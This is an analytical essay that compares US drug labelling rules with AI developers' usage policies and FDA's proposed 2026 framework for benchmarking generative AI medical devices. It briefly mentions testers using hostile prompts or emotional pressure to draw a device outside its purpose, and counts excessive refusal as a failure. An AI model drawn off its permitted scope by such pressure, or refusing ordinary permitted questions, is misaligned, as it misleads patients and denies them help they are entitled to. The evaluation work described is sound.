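# Indications, contraindications and off-label use: whether drug labelling rules can be applied to AI systems

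## What a drug label and an AI usage policy each say

In drug regulation, a label is the document in which a manufacturer and a government agency, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in the United States, agree on what a medicine is for. The label lists the uses for which FDA has accepted evidence of benefit and safety (the drug's indications), the situations in which nobody should use the drug because the risk clearly outweighs any benefit (its contraindications), and the other risks a doctor needs to know about. Doctors may still prescribe the drug for purposes outside the label, which is called off-label use.

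Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) publish usage policies that look like drug labels at first glance, because they forbid some uses of a model and attach conditions to others. In 2024 two health researchers, Elaine Nsoesie and Marzyeh Ghassemi, proposed going further by giving AI systems in health care labels modelled on those for prescription medicines. Whether that could work depends on how well each part of the labelling system works for drugs, and on whether that part could apply to anything in AI. The second condition is harder to meet for a general-purpose model, which can do many tasks, than for a program that reads one kind of scan.

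### The parts of a drug label

FDA's *Frequently Asked Questions about Labeling for Prescription Medicines* uses "label" to cover the Prescribing Information for health professionals, the printing on cartons and containers, and the patient leaflets that come with many medicines. Most patients would take the word to mean the sticker on the pharmacy bottle. The relevant part here is the Prescribing Information, which opens with a short summary headed Highlights, followed by up to seventeen numbered sections in a fixed order.

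Section 1 lists the indications, each of which names a recognised disease or condition and often a group of patients. *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* (Bodie, 2021), a report for the US Congress, gives the example of a fentanyl product, taken under the tongue, that is indicated for breakthrough pain in cancer patients who already take opioids around the clock and tolerate them. Giving it to someone with milder pain, or to someone whose body is not used to opioids, falls outside the label. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires substantial evidence of effectiveness for every indication, and a company may not suggest a use in another section that is missing from this one. If the evidence covers only some patients, such as those with mild disease, the company must state that limit.

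Section 4 lists the contraindications, which are situations where a patient's age, sex, illness or other medication creates a substantial risk of harm that no potential benefit makes acceptable. It covers only known hazards, not theoretical ones, and a company that knows of no such situation must print the word "None". FDA (2006) defended this strictness, arguing that including relative or hypothetical hazards makes the section less useful.

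FDA may require a company to print a contraindication or warning about death or serious injury in a box at the front of the drug's labelling, under a heading that contains the word "WARNING". The evidence for a boxed warning ordinarily comes from patients, but serious toxicity in animals can be enough when there are no clinical data.

Section 5, Warnings and Precautions, covers a wider range of risks and has a lower standard of evidence. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a company must add a warning as soon as there is reasonable evidence that the drug causes a significant hazard, without waiting for proof. FDA can also require a warning about a use not on the label if doctors commonly prescribe the drug for that use and it carries a significant risk. Section 8 covers specific populations: pregnant and breastfeeding women, children, older people, and patients with other conditions such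 as kidney or liver disease.

The manufacturer drafts the label and submits it with its data. An FDA review team, which typically includes doctors, statisticians, pharmacologists and specialists in promotional language, asks for more data and edits the text over several rounds. If the two sides cannot agree on the wording, FDA does not approve the drug, so a company that wants to sell it has to accept a text it did not fully choose. After approval, the company must correct the label when new information makes it inaccurate or misleading, and FDA can order changes when it learns of a serious new risk.

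### How US law built the label

Congress added the main elements piecemeal, usually after a disaster. The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 made sellers declare any alcohol or opium and outlawed false or misleading labels. In 1911, the Supreme Court ruled that the Act covered false statements about a drug's ingredients or identity but not false therapeutic claims, according to FDA's *Milestones in U.S. Food and Drug Law*. Congress banned therapeutic claims intended to defraud the next year, but intent was hard to prove.

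In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a liquid sulfa drug, Elixir Sulfanilamide, without testing it. Its solvent, a poisonous chemical related to antifreeze, killed 107 people, many of them children. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act followed in 1938. According to FDA's *The 1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act*, manufacturers now had to prove to FDA that a new drug was safe before selling it, and had to supply adequate directions for safe use. In 1950 a federal appeals court held that those directions must include the purpose for which the seller offers the drug, because otherwise the maker of a worthless remedy could escape the law by not naming the disease it was supposed to treat. A year later Congress required a prescription from a licensed practitioner for drugs that patients cannot use safely on their own.

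Until 1962, a manufacturer had to show only that a drug was safe. Thalidomide, a sedative that FDA had kept off the US market, caused birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, and the alarm helped to pass the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. FDA's *Part III*, a chapter of the agency's history, credits that law with requiring drugs to be effective as well as safe. The modern meaning of an indication, a use with proof of benefit, in effect dates from then. The law also left FDA with a backlog, and in 1966 the agency hired the National Academy of Sciences and its research council to evaluate 4,000 drugs that had reached the market since 1938 on evidence of safety alone.

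The most recent large change was meant to make labels easier to read. They had grown so long and detailed that doctors struggled to find the critical points. FDA ran focus groups and a national survey of physicians, then issued the present format in 2006, with half a page of Highlights at the front, a table of contents and a new order of sections. The format applied only to new drugs and those approved in the previous five years.

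### Why doctors may prescribe off-label

These laws do not dictate what doctors prescribe. Bodie explains that FDA regulates the drug and its manufacturer, while each state regulates its own clinicians and pharmacies. Apart from a few drugs under special restrictions, a licensed physician may prescribe an approved drug for any patient and any purpose. According to FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"*, the prescriber need only judge the use medically appropriate. An off-label use may differ from the approved one in the disease treated (a chemotherapy for one cancer given for another), the form of the drug (an oral solution instead of a capsule), or the dose.

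Doctors prescribe off-label for ordinary reasons. There may be no approved drug for the patient's condition, or the patient may have tried them all. Manufacturers often test a drug only in adults, so a doctor who treats a child has to prescribe it off-label. A company may also decide that trials for a further indication are not worth the money, so the label omits a use that doctors have already adopted. FDA has not weighed the benefits and risks of an off-label use or worked out a dose for it, so it may turn out well or badly. For a contraindicated use, the agency has already accepted that the harm outweighs any benefit.

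### What AI developers forbid, and what they allow on conditions

An AI usage policy is a contract term. The developer writes it alone, the customer accepts it in exchange for access, and the developer enforces it by warning customers or by limiting or closing their accounts. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took its present form on 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, an entry in the ConductAtlas archive. The policy prohibits some uses for everyone, sets requirements for high-risk uses, and adds rules for cases such as chatbots and products for minors.

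The usage policy's prohibitions fall under fifteen headings. Most serve a different purpose from contraindications, though they look similar. A contraindication protects a patient who takes the drug in good faith, while a ban on designing weapons, writing malware or running scams protects third parties from a customer who means harm. Such a ban is more like the law against drug trafficking.

A smaller group of clauses more closely resembles contraindications. Anthropic forbids customers to use its models to make or suggest decisions about whom to arrest, charge, sentence or release. It also forbids using them to infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. A police force or an employer might want to do either in good faith, but the company appears to have decided that the risk is unacceptable whatever the benefit, as with a contraindication. However, FDA allows only known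 hazards in section 4, whereas Anthropic cites no studies or incidents to support its bans.

These judgments also vary between companies. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, likewise prohibit weapons development, and they prohibit predicting that a person will commit a crime from personal traits or profiling alone. But OpenAI permits law-enforcement uses it has reviewed and approved, including some in areas that Anthropic prohibits for customers generally. Anthropic may also write different restrictions into its contracts with certain government customers.

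Some uses are neither banned nor harmless, and the developers allow them on conditions. Anthropic names eleven high-risk areas, including medicine, law, credit, employment, housing and public benefits. If a model recommends a diagnosis, a dose, a loan refusal or a dismissal, a qualified person with authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The reviewer needs a licence if the law requires one for the work. The person affected must also be told that AI was involved. These requirements do not cover general information, such as how a treatment works, but they apply once a chatbot relates that information to one person's symptoms. Some decisions wholly in the person's favour, such as paying an insurance claim, need no human review. If a model controls equipment that could injure someone, including a device that delivers a drug, Anthropic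 requires a person who can stop it, and any limits on force or dose must operate independently of the model. Anthropic's 2025 *Usage policy update* described the high-risk rules as requirements for consumer-facing uses. The current rules apply to anyone who uses the models for these purposes.

The other large developers set much the same condition. OpenAI forbids customers to automate high-stakes actions in twelve areas without human review. It also forbids them to offer tools that give tailored advice that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* bars automated decisions that materially harm a person's rights in fields such as health care and employment, unless a human supervises them.

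These clauses resemble the prescription rule of 1951 more than anything on a drug label, because they put a professional between the product and the person it affects. But while a doctor can look up the trial results in section 14 of the Prescribing Information, a loan officer who reviews a model's refusals has no equivalent document for that task.

### Whether any AI document contains an indication

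An indication is a claim that a product works for a named purpose, backed by evidence that someone other than the seller has checked. Drug sellers have had to state a product's purpose since 1950. The three AI usage policies make no such claim. Customers may do anything the developer does not forbid or restrict, and Anthropic warns only that its products "may not be suitable for all use cases".

OpenAI's provision for "OpenAI-approved use" comes nearest to a drug indication. OpenAI may exempt a particular partner from a restriction, but only for a specific use and under specific conditions, which makes the exemption as narrow as any indication. The seller grants this approval, and the factors OpenAI lists for the decision are the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitment to comply. They do not include proof that the model does the job well. Anthropic runs verification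 programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences through which applicants can obtain adjusted safeguards. These programmes also govern access without a finding that the model performs well at the work.

OpenAI once had something closer to drug approval. The changelog beneath its policies shows that in 2021 the company kept a list of uses it would almost always approve, and by 2022 it had an "App Review" in which developers submitted applications and waited for a decision. In October 2022 OpenAI let developers proceed without waiting, and in November it stopped requiring them to register applications and turned to monitoring for violations. A leading developer therefore tried a version of use-by-use review and quickly gave it up, but this is weak evidence that such review cannot work, because the changelog gives no reason for dropping registration.

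Some terms do state what a particular product is not for. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, dating from April 2026, describes Co-Scientist, a tool that suggests experimental approaches, as "not intended, validated or approved for clinical use". The wording comes from medical regulation. Customers can learn from it that clinical use has not been validated, but not which uses, if any, have been.

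Evidence about a model's performance appears in a separate document, the model card, which the developer publishes with the model to describe its purpose, tests and limits. Developers call the longer version for a large model a system card. These cards are the closest AI counterpart to the Clinical Studies section of a drug label, but the developer chooses the tests, and no regulator has to approve the text before release. Health researchers have designed stricter formats, such as the "model facts" label for clinicians that *Toward Patient-Centered AI Fact Labels* describes.

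"Off-label" is an awkward term for a general-purpose model because the developer has neither vouched for nor forbidden some uses, such as asking a chatbot to plan a week of meals. A workable definition is use outside what the developer states or permits, including breaking a ban or skipping a required human review.

### The proposal for responsible-use labels

In a commentary in *Nature Computational Science*, Nsoesie, of Boston University, and Ghassemi, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, propose a label that would supply the missing positive statement for health care. Eva (2024), in *Using labels to limit AI misuse in health*, lists its eight parts. Two, approved usage and unapproved usage, define what the system is for. Four deal with risk: possible side effects, adverse reactions, warnings and precautions, and use in particular groups of people. The other two disclose the studies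 already carried out and the algorithm's "ingredients".

Ghassemi said in an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions* that a label should make obvious the time, place and manner of a model's intended use. Time matters because medical practice changes. Data from the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, reflect very different habits from data gathered before it. Place matters because a model trained in one location tends to do worse in another. These facts help a hospital judge whether a model that predicts a single outcome suits its own patients. They are less informative for a generative model, which can take on many tasks, so its label has to be explicit about the manner of use.

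Ghassemi's example is a generative model that reads a patient's clinical notes and proposes billing codes. The developer evaluates it for that task and discloses that it overbills for some conditions and under-recognises others. A hospital that knows this can check the codes. Nothing technical stops the same hospital from asking the model which patients should see a specialist. A condition the model tends to miss, which would have left a line off a bill, could then leave a patient without a referral. A responsible-use label would presumably list billing under approved usage and referrals under unapproved usage.

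Under Anthropic's usage policy, by contrast, deciding who gets specialist care would fall within the high-risk area of healthcare access, so the hospital could go ahead if a qualified person reviewed the recommendations and patients knew about the AI. But the policy would not include the fact the reviewer most needs, which is that the model under-recognises certain conditions.

The proposal also differs from a drug label by including an entry for "Unapproved usage". Drug labels do not normally list unapproved uses, although FDA may require a statement that evidence is lacking when a use is common, or commonly believed to work, and the evidence is against it. The proposal's eight parts include no separate entry for contraindications. "Unapproved usage" is a poor substitute because it would group untested uses with those known to do harm.

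Ghassemi told MIT News that developers and deployers (the organisations that build a model into a service) should do the initial labelling, and that their claims should then be validated before deployment, perhaps with agencies of the US Department of Health and Human Services involved. Ghassemi also expects that having to label models would improve them, since a developer would not want to disclose having trained one only on dialogue from male chatbot users. That is plausible, but nobody has yet tested it on a mandatory label of this kind.

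### Medical AI is a device in law

Although the proposal copies the drug label, US law treats medical AI as a device, not a drug. In 1976 Congress created separate rules for devices that require some products to get FDA approval before sale and others to meet performance standards. Doctors can also use devices off-label, as *Automated Contouring and Planning in Radiation Therapy* notes in discussing AI. The counterpart of a drug's indication is a device's statement of intended use. *How AI should be used in radiology* found that these statements were incomplete or ambiguous for a significant number of the commercial products in one online catalogue.

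*From assistance to autonomy* describes a webcast FDA convened in January 2026 on labelling AI-enabled heart devices, where researchers reported that telling patients about regulatory approval, performance and a clinician's oversight raised their trust by 14 to 19 per cent. A drug label is supposed to ensure correct use, which is a different outcome from trust.

General-purpose models mostly fall outside device law, and for them the match with the drug label is as follows.

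| Part of the drug label | Nearest counterpart for a general-purpose model | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Indications | **Empty** | Developers permit uses by default and submit no evidence for any of them |
| Contraindications | Bans in usage policies | Most target deliberate misuse, and none needs evidence of a known hazard |
| Boxed warning | **Empty** | No regulator selects the gravest risk and puts it first |
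| Warnings and precautions | Limits described in model cards; human review for high-risk uses | The developer decides what to include |
| Specific populations | Rules for products that serve minors | Rules of conduct, with no data on how the model performs for each group |
| Clinical studies | Tests reported in model cards | The developer chooses the tests, and they need not match any particular use |
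| Regulator's agreement to the text | **Empty** | The developer writes and revises the text alone |

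## Approving each use or testing general competence

No document for a general-purpose model contains an indication, because developers submit no evidence for any particular use. Regulators could require evidence for each use, as FDA does with drugs, or they could test a model's general competence, much as medical boards examine doctors. In August 2026, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* outlined a test of general competence for such devices.

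### What a drug company must prove for each use

Since 1962 the law has required substantial evidence for each indication, and that evidence must come from adequate and well-controlled studies, which the Code of Federal Regulations describes. Investigators compare patients who take the drug with a control group, which may receive a placebo, a different dose, an established treatment or nothing. They must confirm that participants have the disease, assign them to groups in a way that limits bias (usually at random), and measure the results by a well-defined and reliable method. For decades FDA generally expected two such trials for each use, though since 1997 the law has let it accept one trial with confirmatory evidence.

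The trials determine how broad the indication can be. If every participant was an adult with moderate asthma who took 10 milligrams a day, the company has evidence for that condition, population and dose. To add another use, it files a supplemental application with clinical data for that use, even though the drug has not changed. FDA weighs benefit against risk, and both depend on the patient. A drug that causes severe nausea may be worth taking for cancer but not for a headache.

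When FDA reviews a new use for a drug, it can rely in part on safety data from earlier trials. It can also extrapolate from adults to children when the disease and the drug's effect are similar enough in both, usually with extra data on dosing. In 2017 it approved the cancer drug pembrolizumab for solid tumours with a particular defect in DNA repair, wherever in the body they arose. The trials covered 149 patients with 15 kinds of cancer, several of them represented by a single patient. FDA accepted so little evidence for the rarer cancers because the shared defect gave a biological reason to expect the drug to work in all of them.

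A regulator of AI would need a similar reason to treat success on one task as evidence for another, and researchers do not yet have a dependable one. The billing model in Ghassemi's example might assign codes well but still be bad at choosing which patients should see a specialist.

### An indication for a sepsis alert and for a chatbot

A narrow AI product can have an indication much like a drug's. Take a hospital program that watches for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat within hours. An invented label for it, with invented numbers, might read:

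> The device estimates the risk that an adult on a general medical or surgical ward will develop sepsis within six hours. It reads vital signs, laboratory results and medication orders every 15 minutes and alerts the patient's nurse when the risk exceeds 8 per cent. A clinician must examine the patient before ordering treatment. The manufacturer has not established how the device performs in children, pregnant women or intensive-care patients.

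The manufacturer could test every part of this by switching the alerts on in randomly chosen wards, leaving the others with their usual monitoring, and comparing deaths and time to treatment. A manufacturer filling in the same form for a general chatbot would leave most of it blank.

| Field | Sepsis alert | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Condition or task | Onset of sepsis within six hours | **Empty**: each user chooses the task |
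| Population | Adults on general wards | **Empty**: the user, or anyone the user asks about |
| Intended user | The patient's nurse | Partly filled: the developer can set a minimum age but does not know the user's expertise |
| Setting | Hospitals with electronic records | **Empty**: anywhere with an internet connection |
| Input | A fixed list of measurements | Filled, but with no limit: any text, image or file |
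| Output (the nearest thing to a dose) | One alert at a stated threshold | **Empty**: length, content and firmness vary, even for the same question |
| Comparator | The ward's usual monitoring | **Empty**: the alternative could be a doctor, a search engine or nothing |
| Measure of benefit | Earlier treatment, fewer deaths | **Empty**: no single outcome suits both a recipe and a question about chest pain |
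| Known limits | Groups the trial left out | Filled in general terms, such as a tendency to invent facts |

The chatbot's developer can describe the product but not its use, whereas a deployer that builds the same model into a single-purpose service can often describe both. FDA gave its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts, a hypothetical example. According to Mondaq, it was a prescription device, based on a large language model, that treats major depressive disorder in adults without a therapist. That description already includes a condition, a population and a route of supply. The committee wanted randomised controlled trials before sale, with patients followed over time. Experts also warned of "scope creep", meaning use of the device beyond its purpose and the settings in which its maker had validated it.

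Few such products have reached FDA's formal review. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services told MedTech Dive that FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component but none enabled by generative AI. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a guide from a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review, seems to conflict with that statement. It cites an UpDoc product, cleared in December 2025, as a narrow use of a language model under a clinician's supervision. The disagreement may be about definitions, since Innolitics describes UpDoc's product as a conversational layer around a fixed protocol. If so, the protocol is the part that most resembles an ordinary device and the easiest part to write an indication for.

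### How many tests each use would need

Suppose a regulator did insist on evidence for every use of a chatbot, and wanted to be confident that the model makes a serious error in fewer than 1 answer in 1,000. Testers give it *n* independent cases and find no serious errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of that clean result is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5 per cent. At any higher error rate, a clean run would be even less likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives

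*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. To get the bound down to 1 in 1,000, the testers need about 3,000 cases without a serious error. If they find one error, they need about 4,700 cases in total for the same bound, and if they find two, about 6,300.

A good model can easily fail this test. A model that makes a serious error in 1 answer in 3,000, a third of the permitted rate, has about a 63 per cent chance of making at least one in 3,000 cases. To have a 90 per cent chance of making none, it would need a true error rate of roughly 1 in 28,000.

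For a general-purpose model with 200 uses, an illustrative and probably low number, the regulator needs 600,000 graded cases. If the developer releases four versions a year and repeats the tests for each, the total is 2.4 million. At ten minutes a case, clinicians would need 400,000 hours to grade them, about a year's work for 200 people. Some uses with too many errors would still pass. If the true error rate were 1 in 1,000 for all 200 uses, about ten of them would show no errors in testing by chance.

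These figures exaggerate the burden in some respects. A wrong recipe seldom matters as much as a wrong dose, so many uses could have a looser limit, and evidence from one version may partly carry over to the next. Software can also do much of the grading. According to Innolitics, FDA would hold a language model that grades a device to the same independence rules as a human expert, which suggests the agency is open to automated grading. A developer can run 2.4 million prompts far more easily than it can hire 200 clinicians. But if the software misses half of the serious mistakes, 3,000 apparently clean cases support a limit of only 1 in 500.

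### Why more testing may not fix the estimate

The rule of three assumes that test cases are independent and that testers draw them from the same population of cases the product will be used on. A hospital can roughly satisfy both assumptions for the sepsis alert by running the program on a random sample of last year's admissions. The result may not hold at another hospital, but that hospital can test the program on a sample of its own admissions.

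Nobody has a list of all the questions people will put to a chatbot, so testers tend to write cases from templates or take them from existing collections. Suppose they write 100 clinical scenarios and produce 30 variations of each. Variations of a scenario test much the same knowledge, so a model that gets one right will probably get most of the others right, and it may fail every variation of a scenario it gets wrong. With a correlation of 0.5 between results within a scenario, a standard adjustment reduces the 3,000 cases to the equivalent of about 190 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 65. Adding another thousand variations of each scenario would hardly lower it.

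A low average error rate can also hide a higher rate in one group. If 5 per cent of the 3,000 cases involve pregnant women, testers who find no errors in those 150 cases can conclude only that the error rate for this group is probably below 1 in 50. A label for the sepsis alert could exclude a group that the trial barely covered, but the chatbot will still answer a pregnant user, and may have no information that she is pregnant.

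People also adjust their questions in response to the model's answers, so the relevant test case is the whole conversation, and there are far more possible conversations than opening questions. Some users deliberately look for inputs that make the model fail, and a random sample of ordinary questions can't predict how often they will succeed. Public test questions are also less reliable because they may have been in the model's training data. After release, a developer can sample real conversations, which are much closer to actual use. But by then people are already relying on the answers, and the sample provides little information about uses that become popular a year later.

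FDA accepts much of this reasoning. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the agency doubts its usual method of testing a representative sample of inputs and outputs is practical for generative devices, because the range may be too large.

### The case for examining AI as medicine examines doctors

No examination covers every patient a doctor will meet, so medical boards test a sample of knowledge and skills, and hospitals then supervise new doctors for years before they practise alone. Several researchers have proposed treating AI the same way. Innolitics lists three papers that FDA cites: one by Freyer and colleagues in *Nature Medicine* (2025), one by Patel and Blumenthal in *JAMA Health Forum* (2026), and a licensing framework by Bergman, Wachter and Emanuel in *JAMA* (2026). In FDA's summary, as Eglovitch quotes it, two recent studies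 conclude that generative AI is too broad, adaptive and opaque for current device rules, and propose licensing examinations, supervised practice, regular re-evaluation and public reporting instead.

*Experts propose new framework for overseeing GenAI*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society (RAPS), gives more detail on a proposal of this kind. Its proponents would treat generative AI as a new form of intelligence rather than a traditional device. A system would take conventional certification exams, then work under supervision and have to meet the standards human clinicians meet during training. The proponents do not regard medical certification as a literal blueprint. In *JAMA Internal Medicine*, Eric Bressman, an internist at the University of Pennsylvania, and colleagues have also proposed a form of clinical licensure, according to Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require “Clinical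 Licensure” of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026).

The analogy depends on examination scores predicting how well someone will handle problems that weren't on the examination. A doctor who answers a hard question about kidney failure can almost certainly recognise a patient who has stopped breathing, because people learn medicine in a fairly predictable order and share a great deal of common sense. An AI model's abilities are less even. It may answer the hard question but fail a reworded easy one, so the same score supports a weaker prediction. A model's mistakes can also affect more people than one doctor's, because the model repeats them wherever a hospital or company has installed it.

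FDA has borrowed the method of assessment from these proposals but not the licence. Its discussion paper of 18 August 2026 covers only products that legally count as medical devices, and FDA would test the finished device, including its prompts, safeguards and interface, for its intended use. The underlying general-purpose model, which FDA calls a foundation model, would not qualify by itself. The law firm Wilson Sonsini infers that benchmark results for a foundation model alone are unlikely to show that a device built on it is competent. The device would still have an intended use, but this can be much broader than a drug's indication, and FDA would test a sample of skills across it instead of requiring a trial for every condition.

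### How FDA would sort devices by risk

FDA proposes to place each function of a device on a grid. One axis measures how independently the function acts. Functions at the lowest level give information without directing anyone to act, such as a score for the risk of future heart disease. Those at the second level direct a person to act, those at the third act under a clinician's supervision, and those at the fourth act alone. The other axis measures the harm that could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

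A use can rank low on one axis and high on the other. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash carries little risk, while advice on adjusting a daily insulin dose carries a lot, although both are only information. An autonomous device that prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat carries less risk than one that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. The FDA would ask for more evidence as the combined risk rises.

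The shift from informing to directing is gradual, and a company cannot turn directive output into information by wording it carefully. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) explains that an output becomes more directive as it grows more specific and personal, even if it avoids words such as "should". FDA adds that a disclaimer such as "talk to your doctor" may not make the output less directive. This is sensible, because an AI system that tells someone with chest pain that the symptoms sound like indigestion has still advised them to stay at home, even if it then suggests seeing a doctor.

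FDA also asks whether some circumstances should raise a device's risk, and Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists several. Patients may be less able than professionals to judge whether an answer is reliable, and generalists less able than specialists. A conversation may start with general facts and end with instructions. A tool that decides whether someone needs urgent care can do harm by sending too few or too many people to hospital.

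This grid has no equivalent on a drug label. A drug for hay fever has to meet the same standard of effectiveness as one for leukaemia, although the FDA accepts more side effects for the leukaemia drug. For devices, the law already lets the amount of evidence vary with risk. Such variation is almost unavoidable for a product with hundreds of possible uses.

### The ten skills FDA would test

The first stage of the proposed assessment is benchmarking, in which the company runs large numbers of test cases outside patient care. The company would state its methods and pass marks beforehand, and graders would have to be independent of both the company and the model's developer. FDA names ten elements and would choose among them according to the device's purpose and risk.

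| Group | Element | What testers would look for |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Recognising emergencies | How quickly the device refers a worsening patient, and whether it refers too few or too many |
| Safety | Scope maintenance | Whether hostile prompts, emotional pressure or a long conversation draw it outside its purpose |
| Safety | Calibration and deferral | False confidence where the evidence is disputed or out of date |
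| Clinical proficiency | Knowledge and task performance | Command of current guidelines, contraindications and drug interactions |
| Clinical proficiency | Gathering and analysing information | Useful follow-up questions, and no rush to a diagnosis |
| Clinical proficiency | Work with quantities | Doses adjusted for weight or kidney function, and detection of implausible values |
| Clinical proficiency | Communication | Language the user understands, without coercion or encouragement to over-rely on the device |
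| Generalisability | Robustness | Consistent answers when testers repeat, reword or reorder the input |
| Generalisability | Performance across groups | Results for different demographic groups, dialects, accents and reading levels |
| Agentic ability | Planning and acting over several steps | Detection of errors in other software, and a pause for human approval before anything irreversible |

The last element applies only to agentic devices, which carry out a series of actions and may use other software to do so.

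Scope maintenance matters most for the comparison with drugs, because it lets a company measure how well a device stays on-label. Unlike a tablet, which acts on whoever swallows it, a device for depression can detect a question about chest pain and decline to diagnose it, and a tester can count how often it does. Innolitics notes that excessive refusal also counts as a failure, so a company could not pass by making a device that answers almost nothing. However, the measured rate would apply only to the kinds of pressure the testers tried, and a determined user may find others.

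Testing skills takes far fewer cases than testing each use. At 3,000 cases each, ten skills require 30,000 cases per version of a device, compared with 600,000 for 200 separate uses. This reduction depends entirely on the assumption that a device which calculates doses correctly in the test cases will also do so for other drugs and patients. That assumption is plausible for a device with one fairly coherent purpose, such as managing diabetes between appointments, and a company can check it. For a chatbot that also drafts wills and reviews tenancy agreements, ten medical skills would cover only a fraction of what people do with it.

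### Confirmation in clinical settings

FDA recognises that a benchmark may miss problems that appear only with real users and real workflows. The second stage is therefore clinical confirmation, for which it describes five methods, roughly in order of rigour and of exposure to patients:

- In a retrospective evaluation, the company runs the device on data from past patients.
- In a shadow deployment, the device works on live cases but its outputs are hidden from the people giving care.
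- In standardised patient interactions, trained actors play patients, as they do in medical school examinations.
- In clinician adjudication, qualified doctors judge how the device handled real cases.
- In a prospective study, investigators follow new patients, sometimes in a randomised trial.

Only the last of these resembles the evidence behind a drug's indication, and FDA would not require it of every device. A shadow deployment can show whether a device agrees with doctors, but not whether patients recover faster when doctors see its advice. A drug company could not get an indication for a new medicine by showing agreement with experts. But a retrospective study may be enough for a low-risk tool whose mistakes a clinician can spot.

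FDA also has to decide how well a device must perform, because open-ended questions often have no single correct answer. Its paper suggests comparing a device with a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice" (quoted in Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors*, 2026). If a clinician will always use the device, it may be better to test the two together, according to Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Wilson Sonsini notes that the paper also raises the option of comparing the device with what a patient would probably get without it, which may be a long wait for a specialist or no care at all.

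Whether a device is approved could depend on what it is compared with. A device that performs slightly worse than the median doctor would fail that comparison but might still help people in a town with no doctor. It could harm patients if a hospital used it to replace a specialist. Drug regulation has a similar problem, since a new drug may work better than a placebo but worse than the best existing treatment. However, a drug's trial and label at least show which comparison the company made.

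Comparing a device with clinicians still requires large samples. Suppose that clinicians make a particular error in 5 per cent of cases and that FDA would tolerate up to 2 percentage points more from a device. Each side would need about 1,500 cases under a conventional calculation that allows a 5 per cent risk of passing a device that exceeds this tolerance and an 80 per cent chance of passing one that equals the clinicians. If the error occurs in 1 case in 1,000 and the tolerance is 1 more per 1,000, each side needs about 12,000. Comparing rates of rare errors therefore takes more cases than testing a device against an absolute limit. FDA has asked for advice on sample sizes but has not proposed any.

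### Accepting less certainty before sale

The paper's most important question is whether FDA should accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before sale if the company monitors it more closely afterwards, for instance by repeating the benchmarks and having clinicians review samples of its output. The initial assessment would then serve as a baseline for later versions. A company could test each update against the same set of skills, so it would not have to start again with every new version.

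Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, doubts that FDA will go through with it. FDA guidance already allows data collected after sale to fill some gaps in the evidence for other devices, but in the experience of Lenz, an expert on device regulation, the agency has been reluctant to accept this substitution. The backlog of unproven drugs that FDA faced after 1962 suggests another reason for caution. A regulator that lets products onto the market on weaker evidence must be able and willing to remove them later, when patients and hospitals have come to depend on them.

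The supplier of a model may change it without consulting the companies that build on it, and may not tell them how it works. FDA suggests a voluntary master file in which the supplier would confidentially describe the model's architecture, training data sources, known failures and update policy. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, told MedTech Dive that FDA has a similar arrangement for drugs, under which the maker of a gel capsule can tell the agency about its ingredients without telling the drug company. Approval of the capsule for one drug does not authorise its use in another. A master file likewise would not authorise a model for any medical use, and the device company would still have to prove its own product safe and effective.

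### What critics want changed

FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device manufacturers and developers of general-purpose models, supports the idea of a risk grid but objects to testing for "competency". It argues that a general finding of competence would imply human-like abilities the device may not have. It wants companies to show how a device performs, under its intended conditions of use, on defined tasks such as gathering information from a patient, identifying treatments or recognising when someone needs urgent care. It also wants the evaluation to show where the device is unreliable.

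This objection is strong against a licence for AI, because a licensed doctor may practise across the whole of medicine. It is weaker against FDA's paper, which ties the assessment to the finished device and its intended use, and whose list of skills overlaps heavily with the Chamber's list of tasks. The Chamber's tasks are also not indications in the drug sense. "Identifying treatments" names no disease, population or outcome, so a company that tested it would still be relying on performance in some diseases to predict performance in others. The practical difference is what the company could claim afterwards. A statement that a device is reliable at taking a history but unreliable at choosing antibiotics is more useful to a hospital than a single pass.

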